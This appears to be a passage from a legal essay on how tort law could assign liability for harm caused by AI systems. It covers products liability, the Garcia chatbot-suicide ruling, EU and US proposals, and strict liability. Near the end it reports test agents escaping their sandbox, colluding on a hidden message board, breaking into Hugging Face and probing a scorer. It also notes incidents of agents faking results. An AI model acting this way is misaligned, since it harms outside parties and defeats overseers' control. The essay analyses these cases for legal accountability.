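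Ball expects customers to prefer a guaranteed payment to the uncertain outcome of a lawsuit. Prices would also reflect risk before anyone was injured, so the dosage firm might pay less if it installed an automatic check. He would let lawmakers set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to publish basic information about their models' reliability and safety. He does not think the system could deal with catastrophes on its own, and gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that accidentally starts a pandemic while using an AI scientist.

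His proposal suits a dispute between the dosage firm and the model developer if the firm has real bargaining power, but it does not suit the patient, who has no contract with either. A reader's comment on the essay makes this objection and adds that the terms a bystander would accept depend on her rights under tort law. If she can sue for $1 million, a company has to offer her close to that amount before she will give up the claim. If the law already shields the company, it has little reason to offer her anything.

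Ball allows for contracts that compensate third parties, and the patient could benefit from one. But two companies cannot waive her right to sue, so the liability shield would have to come from a legislature. To protect her, the legislature would have to require a minimum payment to injured third parties and give them a way to enforce it.

Even without a shield, contracts can also help the patient. A developer that faces joint liability has good reason to require its customers to carry insurance, since it may otherwise have to pay their share. If the dosage firm had $700,000 of insurance, she would recover her full $1 million even in a state with several liability.

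## Deciding whether the AI system is a product

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that somebody was careless. If the dosage assistant counts as a product, she can instead prove that it was defective and that the defect injured her. She can also usually sue every business in the chain that sold it, even one that did nothing wrong. AI companies therefore have good reason to deny that their systems are products, as OpenAI does in the Florida shooting suits.

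### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect, such as the flaw in the glass bottle, is a departure from the product's intended design. This category suits physical goods better than software, because every copy of a program is normally the same. The ALI Adviser gives the example of an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate in response to specific physical triggers. The developer of a language model, by contrast, never decided the right answer to each question, so the model may have been working as built when it turned "1,0 mg" into 10 mg.

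A design defect affects the whole product line, and American courts use two tests to identify one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is easy to apply to the dosage assistant, since any patient expects her instructions to match her prescription. It is harder to say what an ordinary person expects from a general chatbot that warns users about its mistakes.

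The test can also leave people who never used the product without compensation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertiliser that they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An AI developer could similarly argue that its chatbot did what the attacker using it expected. Ramakrishnan calls this reasoning malformed, because the injured person's expectations are the ones that matter.

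Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In many states the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have adopted at an acceptable cost.

A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. If the dosage firm knew that its assistant misread decimal commas and sold it without telling the clinics, the assistant would be defective for this reason alone.

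### How strict the design test is

Suppose the patient argues that the assistant should have had an automatic check, which would have cost $20,000 a year and reduced the expected cost of injuries by $45,000. A jury would use these figures to decide whether the firm was careless in a negligence case, or whether the design was defective under the risk-utility test. Either way, the patient has to name a missing precaution and will probably need an expert to show that it was feasible.

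Claims about warnings also come close to negligence, because they depend on what a reasonable maker would have told its customers. Ramakrishnan adds that even the stricter tests, for manufacturing defects and consumer expectations, tend in practice to make a strong inference of carelessness conclusive. Strict products liability is therefore often closer to negligence than its name suggests.

But the burden of proof can differ. California's standard jury instruction on risk and utility requires the plaintiff to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced, she wins, whereas she would lose an ordinary negligence claim. This could matter a great deal to the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, because most of the evidence about GPT-4o's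 design is in OpenAI's files.

A products claim also carries a risk, because a family that loses on design defect may lose a related negligence claim too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that its maker had designed it negligently.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The court took her allegations as true because it was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss.

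Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with characters, including fictional people and supposed therapists. Many insisted that they were real. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within months he became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause.

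His parents took his phone away on 23 February. Five days later he found it and told one of the characters that he could come home to her right now. The reply encouraged him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two men had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021, Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied the new company with cloud computing from 2023, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

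### What the court decided in May 2025

Florida's rule on strict liability does not define "product". Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. For example, they have rejected suits that blamed video games for inspiring violence. But some courts distinguish between content and the software that delivers it. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by a plaintiff who claimed the app had distracted the driver who hit him.

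In her complaint, Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not verify users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to report problems or block indecent content. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

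This distinction will be hard to apply. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a plaintiff could say that about almost any harmful output. Suppose a developer trains a model to agree with its users, and it agrees with a user's delusion. The plaintiff will argue that the training was a design choice, and the developer will argue that her complaint is about the content of the model's output.

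The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. If a later court holds that it is, many claims about chatbots will be harder to win, whether in negligence or products liability.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would require them to prevent his suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on custody or control, but relied on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm must take care to reduce it. The defendants had released the app to the public and were in a position to control the risk. This reasoning helps the Florida shooting victims if they base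 their claims on OpenAI's own conduct.

Conway let two claims against Google continue. Garcia had adequately alleged that Google was liable as a component maker because it had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating it. Character Technologies' use of methods similar to ones Google had made public would not have been enough. She had also adequately alleged that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and she pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. Google replied that it did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

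By January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle. No jury tested the allegations, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### How far other courts have gone

Courts have disagreed about whether other kinds of software are products. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal court in California let plaintiffs bring product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms. A California state judge held the same year that such platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims to go ahead.

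Ramakrishnan thinks these rulings may signal a general shift towards treating software as a product, but he describes the law as unsettled. He reads *Garcia* as holding that chatbots built on language models are products, which is broader than what Conway wrote. The suits against OpenAI may produce clearer rulings.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an older case about a book, may matter more for the dosage assistant. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the guide was not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass. The dosage assistant is more like a chart than a book, since clinics buy it to do one technical job and rely on the result.

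### Sharkey's case for products liability

Catherine Sharkey's argument starts with medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally requires makers to prove that a device is safe and effective before they sell it. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that this suits AI badly because a device that keeps learning after its release would need a new submission for every change. The FDA is therefore moving towards lighter approval and closer monitoring of devices already in use.

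Sharkey (2024) argues that products liability should continue to deter makers and produce information about risks, especially until the new monitoring system is in place. A lawsuit over a faulty medical device can reveal how often it fails. The FDA can use that information to write better rules, which can then help courts decide what counts as a defect. She thinks the same framework could work for AI in general because it can respond to products that keep changing.

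Her framework fits the dosage assistant well, since the assistant does a similar job to a medical device. It fits frontier models less well, because no federal agency approves them before release. Lawsuits would still produce information, but no equivalent of the FDA would exist to use it.

Critics also object that products liability focuses on the finished product rather than how the company made it. Sharkey replies that plaintiffs can rely on the developer's choices, such as how it cleaned its training data and tested its models. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks jurors may be confused, because nobody designed the model's weights in the usual sense. If the real complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" addresses the testing only indirectly.

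Some careless conduct has nothing to do with the model's design. Suppose a developer relies on employees to review suspicious conversations, and they overlook a user who is plainly planning a cyberattack. The company was careless even if the model was as safe as anyone could make it. A negligence claim can cover the model, the automatic monitoring and the employees together.

### When nothing has been sold

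Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that products liability covers only products that a business has sold or otherwise distributed. Many of the worst risks of frontier development arise before a model is distributed, or even if it never is. The table applies his analysis to six cases in which a careless developer's model injures someone.

| What happened | Does negligence law apply? | Does products liability apply? |
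|---|---|---|
| An insider stole the weights | Yes | No |
| The developer gave a private copy to an untrustworthy outside tester | Yes | No |
| The developer used the model only inside the firm | Yes | No |
| The developer published the weights with no commercial motive | Yes, unless a court makes an exception | Almost certainly not |
| The developer published the weights to promote its other business | Yes, unless a court makes an exception | Arguably |
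| The developer sold access through an API | Yes | Yes, if the model is a product |

The third case has already occurred in the break-in at Hugging Face, but internal deployment can also cause more ordinary harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The agent confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The company has not sold the agent to anyone, so the brother has no product liability claim.

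Courts could stretch the definition of distribution to cover these cases, as some states have done for leased goods. Ramakrishnan warns that this would have side effects. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights for free, and a hobbyist builds a free app with them. If the developer's release counts as distribution, the hobbyist's probably does too, and he could be liable for defects in a model he had no part in making. Courts could write an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

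Because of these gaps, products liability can only supplement negligence. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a negligence case reach a jury on the basis of a clear malfunction would apply whether or not the developer had sold anything. But the gaps are not a reason to reject products liability for models that companies do sell, and Ramakrishnan is open to a form of strict products liability for the most alarming kinds of malfunction.

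### Which developer is more affected

The dosage firm's position would change considerably if the AI system were a product. Suppose the firm took every reasonable precaution but still missed a decimal-comma error that the developer knew about and had not disclosed. The patient then has no negligence claim against the firm.

Under products liability, she may have a claim. The firm sold the finished product, and a manufacturer is generally liable for a defective part it bought from someone else, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. She can also point to the previous version of the model, which read decimal commas correctly, as a reasonable alternative design. The firm would then have to recover the money from the developer, and a contract like OpenAI's could limit that recovery to a year's fees.

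The frontier developer could also face product liability in this example, but it would probably have lost a negligence case anyway because it hid a known fault. When a design claim depends on weighing risk against utility, treating the AI system as a product adds fairly little to the developer's existing duties. Product status does not cover harms from stolen weights or internal testing. It would matter more to a frontier developer that runs its own chatbot, particularly in California, where the developer would have to prove that the chatbot's benefits outweigh its risks.

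Treating the AI system as a product changes more for the application firm than for large developers, even though proposals to extend products liability usually target the developers. Insurance could make the change bearable, since the firm can pass the premium on to its clinics.

### The European Union's answer

The European Union has settled by legislation whether an AI system is a product, a question American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

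The single test of defectiveness is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not pure economic loss.

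The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her with presumptions that the maker can rebut. A court must presume a defect if any of the following is true:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

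Once a claimant proves a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. A patient in Lyon who received a tenfold overdose could probably rely on the obvious malfunction, without needing an expert to explain why the model made the mistake.

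Open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects the software causes. If the ten-person firm built a university's free model into its assistant, the firm would be liable for defects the model caused, but the university would not. A technology company that publishes weights to attract customers is less likely to be exempt, because the answer depends on the company's commercial purpose, as it does in the United States.

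The directive has some of the same limits as American law. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, so it would have a defence if a thief stole the weights of an unreleased model. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

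Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume some causal links. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that depend on carelessness, including most claims for financial loss.

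### Proposals in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A plaintiff could win by showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design or the warnings, though for a design claim she would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. Another provision would make developers strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", however careful they had been. The bill does not define that condition, so courts would have to decide how far the provision extends liability beyond failures of reasonable care.

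The bill goes well beyond ordinary tort law in some respects. It covers financial loss and emotional distress, so it could help the buyer who lost $8,000 to a lying sales agent. It also defines "design" to include training, testing and unexpected behaviour, which answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection that juries would overlook how a company made its model. But a design claim would concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution", so the bill might not cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

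The dosage firm would probably be a developer under the bill, because it wrote the assistant's code, and the clinic would be a deployer. A court would have to dismiss the claim against a clinic that had neither modified nor misused the assistant, provided the firm was in the case and able to pay. If the firm was insolvent, the patient could hold the clinic liable in its place. This would help her collect damages, but could make a blameless clinic pay them.

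The AI LEAD Act would set minimum protections and let states adopt stronger ones. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is meant for states that want to do so. It would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way. Developers would have to prove the alteration, and routine fine-tuning would not count. They would also have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

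The model bill would void contract terms that require customers to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. In the decimal-comma example, the developer could no longer demand its $300,000 back from the dosage firm. But as a business that integrates a frontier model, the firm would still be jointly liable with the developer for harm it helped to cause. The bill also lists weak protection of a model's weights as evidence of a defect, but it relies on each state's existing product law, which may still require a sale.

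The AI LEAD Act has not become law, and rival proposals have now appeared. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley promoted another bill at a hearing on 30 September, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. A week later, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators have also been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed the Senate bill, a state that had adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill might be unable to enforce that state law.

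## Testing whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

Products liability does not cover harm that a frontier developer causes before it sells or releases anything. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities can cover such harm because it does not require a sale or release. But someone harmed by a stolen or escaped model would first have to persuade a judge to add frontier development to a small category of activities that courts seldom expand.

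### From a flooded mine to dynamite

The category goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them, and the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby mine. Rylands had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there at his own peril. The House of Lords agreed, though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

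Some American courts refused to follow *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and flew into a neighbour's buildings. New York's highest court required proof of carelessness, reasoning that society must have factories, machinery and railways, and that everyone accepts some risk in return for the benefits. An AI developer could make much the same argument.

The same court was stricter about blasting. In *Hay v. Cohoes Co.* (1849), it had held a canal company liable, without proof of carelessness, for debris that its blasting threw onto a house. For many years New York applied this rule only to flying debris, so a neighbour whose walls cracked from the vibration had to prove negligence. The court abandoned the distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), after contractors in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite and damaged a garage 125 feet away. It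 accepted that blasting was lawful and useful, but still had to decide whether the blaster or the innocent neighbour should bear the cost of the damage.

### The two modern tests

The American Law Institute turned these cases into a general test. Its first version used the word "ultrahazardous", which some writers still prefer. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

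- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place
- the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors. An activity need not satisfy all of them, but one alone is seldom enough.

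Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A small chance of enormous harm can count as a highly significant risk. The activity's value to the community is no longer considered separately. State courts may use either version, and many still use the six factors.

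Driving shows why common usage matters. Careful drivers still kill people, so driving might well meet the first condition of section 20. But most adults drive, and they impose similar risks on one another. Blasting is different because a contractor exposes a whole street to a danger the neighbours do not create in return.

Even if a court classed frontier development as abnormally dangerous, strict liability might not cover a plaintiff's harm. Section 20 covers only physical harm, which excludes most financial loss, and the harm must be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young, and Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Similarly, if a court classed frontier development as abnormally dangerous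 because of cyberattacks and biological weapons, a family whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot could not rely on the ruling.

The Restatement (Third) also denies strict liability to people who come into contact with a dangerous activity to get some benefit from it, so the doctrine mainly protects strangers to the activity. This limit would probably rule out most strict liability claims by a chatbot's own users.

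### When care would have prevented the accident

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) contains the best-known explanation of the purpose of strict liability. American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, in a railway tank car. The car began leaking in a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes and ordered a clean-up that cost the railway about $981,000. The railway sued and won in the trial court, which held that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

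Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. The lid on an outlet had broken, probably because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. The liquid had not corroded the car or burst out of it. When care would have prevented an accident, the threat of a negligence suit is enough reason for companies to take care. Strict liability is useful for accidents that care cannot prevent, because it gives a company reason to move a dangerous activity, do less of it or find another method. Posner saw no evidence that sending such chemicals around cities would be practical, or even safer, since the detours would be longer.

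He also pointed out that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities", so the danger of acrylonitrile did not settle whether shipping it by rail warranted strict liability. Likewise, a judge has to classify the developer's activity, not the AI model itself. She must decide whether the developer was training the model, selling access to it, publishing its weights or testing it, and how dangerous that activity was.

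Posner's reasoning assumes that victims can prove carelessness when it occurs. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of petrol came loose from a truck and a 17-year-old driver died in the fire. Washington's supreme court imposed strict liability partly because such fires destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Posner accepted this reason but saw no such difficulty with the leaking tank car. People harmed by a frontier developer's model could argue that their case is more like *Siegler*, because nobody can fully reconstruct why the model acted as it did. But a negligence claim usually depends on the developer's tests, alarms and decisions, and records of those can survive.

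### Weil's and Henson's arguments

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. He argues that all three are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when the person responsible is careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, applies the argument to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". Courts could recognise these as abnormally dangerous activities if persuaded of the danger, or state legislatures could tell courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms.

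The argument depends on the claim that developers do not know how to make a powerful model reliably pursue the goals they intend. If that is true, they can take every precaution known to the field and still leave a serious risk. Reasonable care in negligence law does not require precautions that nobody yet knows how to take. Weil thinks courts that accept that frontier development poses a significant risk of human extinction should also classify it as abnormally dangerous. He acknowledges that applying the doctrine to software development would extend it considerably.

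A judge may be reluctant to classify a whole industry as abnormally dangerous because of a catastrophe that has not happened, particularly when experts disagree about its likelihood. Nuclear power is a helpful precedent for Weil, since courts and Congress treated it as exceptionally dangerous before any disaster had occurred.

Henson develops the nuclear comparison by arguing that the makers of both technologies acknowledged that they did not fully understand what their creations could do. Like some other scholars, she thinks AI is too unpredictable for negligence law. She would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires nuclear operators to buy their own cover and contribute to a shared second layer for larger accidents.

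Henson does not apply the six factors to training a frontier model. Her main example is a tool that predicts which patients need extra medical support and favoured White patients over Black ones. She argues that its use may be abnormally dangerous. The example is difficult to reconcile with Posner's reasoning, because the tool's maker could have compared its recommendations for equally ill Black and White patients before selling it. This precaution would not remove every error, but it addresses the racial bias she objects to.

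For AI, Henson would also drop two of the six factors: common usage and the suitability of the place. Location matters little for software that people can use anywhere. Removing common usage would change the doctrine much more, because common usage is the clearest reason ordinary driving is not abnormally dangerous. A legislature could make that change for AI alone, but a trial judge would find it hard to justify. Henson would limit strict liability to injuries to people, land or personal property, and to uses of AI that meet her revised test.

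### Four activities compared

The table applies the six factors to four activities. Application work means activities such as selling the dosage assistant. Some answers depend on the model's capabilities.

| Factor | Application work | Training a frontier model | Releasing it | Deploying it internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Usually low | Low while the model only predicts text; higher once it practises tasks on real computers | Disputed, and dependent on capability | High in some tests of hacking ability |
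| Great harm | Serious, but usually one person at a time | Mainly if the model escapes or someone steals it | Possibly very great | Possibly very great |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Weak: familiar checks remove most of it | Disputed | Stronger for open weights, which nobody can recall | Disputed |
| Not in common usage | Weak: thousands of firms do it | Strong for now | Few firms release such models, but millions use them | Strong for now |
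| Wrong place | Seldom relevant | Seldom relevant | Seldom relevant | Relevant if the test system can reach the internet |
| Dangers outweigh value | Weak | Weak for general training | Depends on the capability and who gets access | Weak, since tests help developers find dangers |
| Likely result today | Negligence | Negligence | Negligence, with a better argument for some open-weight releases | Negligence, but the most plausible candidate for strict liability |

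Application development is not abnormally dangerous under either test. The dosage assistant can make an error that kills a patient, but so can a pharmacist, and the ordinary precautions against such errors are cheap and effective.

The danger of training has become harder to assess. A model that only predicts the next word has almost no way to injure a third party during training. But developers now also train models on computer tasks, sometimes with access to other systems. This training can create much the same risks as internal deployment, so a court should consider what the model could do and what it could access, regardless of how the developer labeled the activity.

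Internal deployment is the most plausible candidate because it avoids the main objections to treating release as abnormally dangerous.

### Sellers, users and thieves

Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. A contractor who blasts with dynamite is strictly liable, but the seller of the dynamite normally is not. Ramakrishnan cites an Oregon decision, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), which required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than the result of improper use. The Restatement (Third) takes the same view of selling guns.

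This follows from the wording of section 20, under which the risk must remain even when "all actors" take reasonable care. If the danger of a released model is that a customer will use it to attack a hospital, the danger disappears when the customer behaves properly. It might remain if the model could launch the attack without anyone asking it to. A developer that offers a model through an API also runs it on its own computers each time a customer sends a request, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer is a user as well as a seller. The rules about guns don't resolve that argument, because a gun maker doesn't operate the gun for its customer.

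A separate problem is whether an owner is liable when a thief causes the harm. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), North Carolina's supreme court held that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not automatically make the owner liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime. Alaska's supreme court reached a different result for explosives in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves had blown up about 80,000 pounds of explosives stored near Anchorage to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The court held that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable despite the crime.

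A frontier developer would compare its weights to the gun, which many people keep lawfully. The victim of an attack with stolen weights would compare them to the explosives. The victim's comparison would be persuasive if the model could help kill thousands of people and the developer kept it in a form that thieves could copy. But weights do not explode in storage, and strong security can make theft less likely. The developer's security would therefore still be central to the case, as it would be in negligence.

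Common usage is another obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly, which would make it increasingly hard to call their development uncommon. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, despite its powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon and Chinese open-source models to do so within a year and a half.

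Frontier development would not necessarily be in common usage just because more companies could do it. If the number of frontier developers rose from five to fifty, training such models would still be far less common than driving. Blasting has remained abnormally dangerous even though explosives are widely available. The Restatement's treatment of electricity gives developers a better argument. One company may run all the wires in a town, but supplying electricity is in common usage because the wires reach almost every home. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is similar, but an unreleased model being tested is not, because the public has no connection to it and benefits only indirectly.

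### A rule for specially dangerous capabilities

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only when the harm results from a capability that makes a model abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan, who describes this proposal before criticising it, gives the example of a model that can design or make new pathogens without human help. The developer would be strictly liable if a terrorist used that ability to start an epidemic, but not if a criminal used the same model to send fraudulent emails more efficiently, because writing emails is a generally useful ability.

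This version answers the objection that strict liability would make developers pay for every crime committed with their help. It would not replace negligence, which would still have to cover most injuries, including those involving a wrong dose or a suicidal user. It also would not remove the difficulty about sellers, although a legislature could.

Ramakrishnan's main objection, apart from the risk that developers will withhold useful services, is that nobody can draw the boundary clearly. A model that can carry out a long attack on a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is less obviously so, and one that finds flaws in simple software probably isn't. Distinguishing between them requires judging how much serious harm each is likely to cause and how strong a reason the developer needs for releasing it, which courts already do in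 negligence cases. He adds that once attackers have such tools anyway, releasing a similar model may help defenders more than attackers.

His point about boundaries is less damaging than it first appears. Tort law often has to draw lines through gradual differences, and judges have in some cases treated dynamite differently from fireworks or petrol. A rule limited to biological weapons would also be more workable than a rule for hacking, because few people have an innocent need for a complete plan to make a new pathogen, whereas the same skill can be used to attack software or repair it.

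### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents without the full safeguards of its public products, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

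According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round these restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and obtained some private data. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack, and the main model involved was a research model the company did not intend to release. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

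OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attackers seem to have been trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work.

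The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators had so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, so their numbers are estimates. They did not investigate how OpenAI's staff had handled the earlier warnings.

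OpenAI's own account contains considerable evidence of carelessness. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's full technical report says that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to one of these evaluations. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

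OpenAI also omitted several other precautions. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It now says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI could have removed suspect tasks or trained the agents to stop when a task seemed impossible.

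On this evidence, the incident looks more like the leaking tank car than a careful blast that went wrong. OpenAI had warnings and a monitoring method it was already using elsewhere. A jury could find carelessness without deciding whether AI development is inherently uncontrollable.

Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, disagrees in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, written in July before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He argues that guardrails for such complex systems are bound to be imperfect, so the remaining risk justifies strict liability, and he calls the incident a perfect example. But he also describes it as a test of an advanced model "with few safeguards", which supports a negligence claim at least as well as one for strict liability.

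Still, some of the facts do support Porcaro. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which ordinary security updates would not have removed. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and concludes that no single control should be assumed fully robust. It also improved its monitors after studying the attack, so its claim about an early alert does not prove that the July version of the monitors would have worked as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the break-in as one company's bad luck, although they vary greatly in seriousness and may include other failures of care.

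A large reduction in risk can also leave a serious remainder. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. Suppose a developer runs 50 risky tests a year, each with a 2% chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

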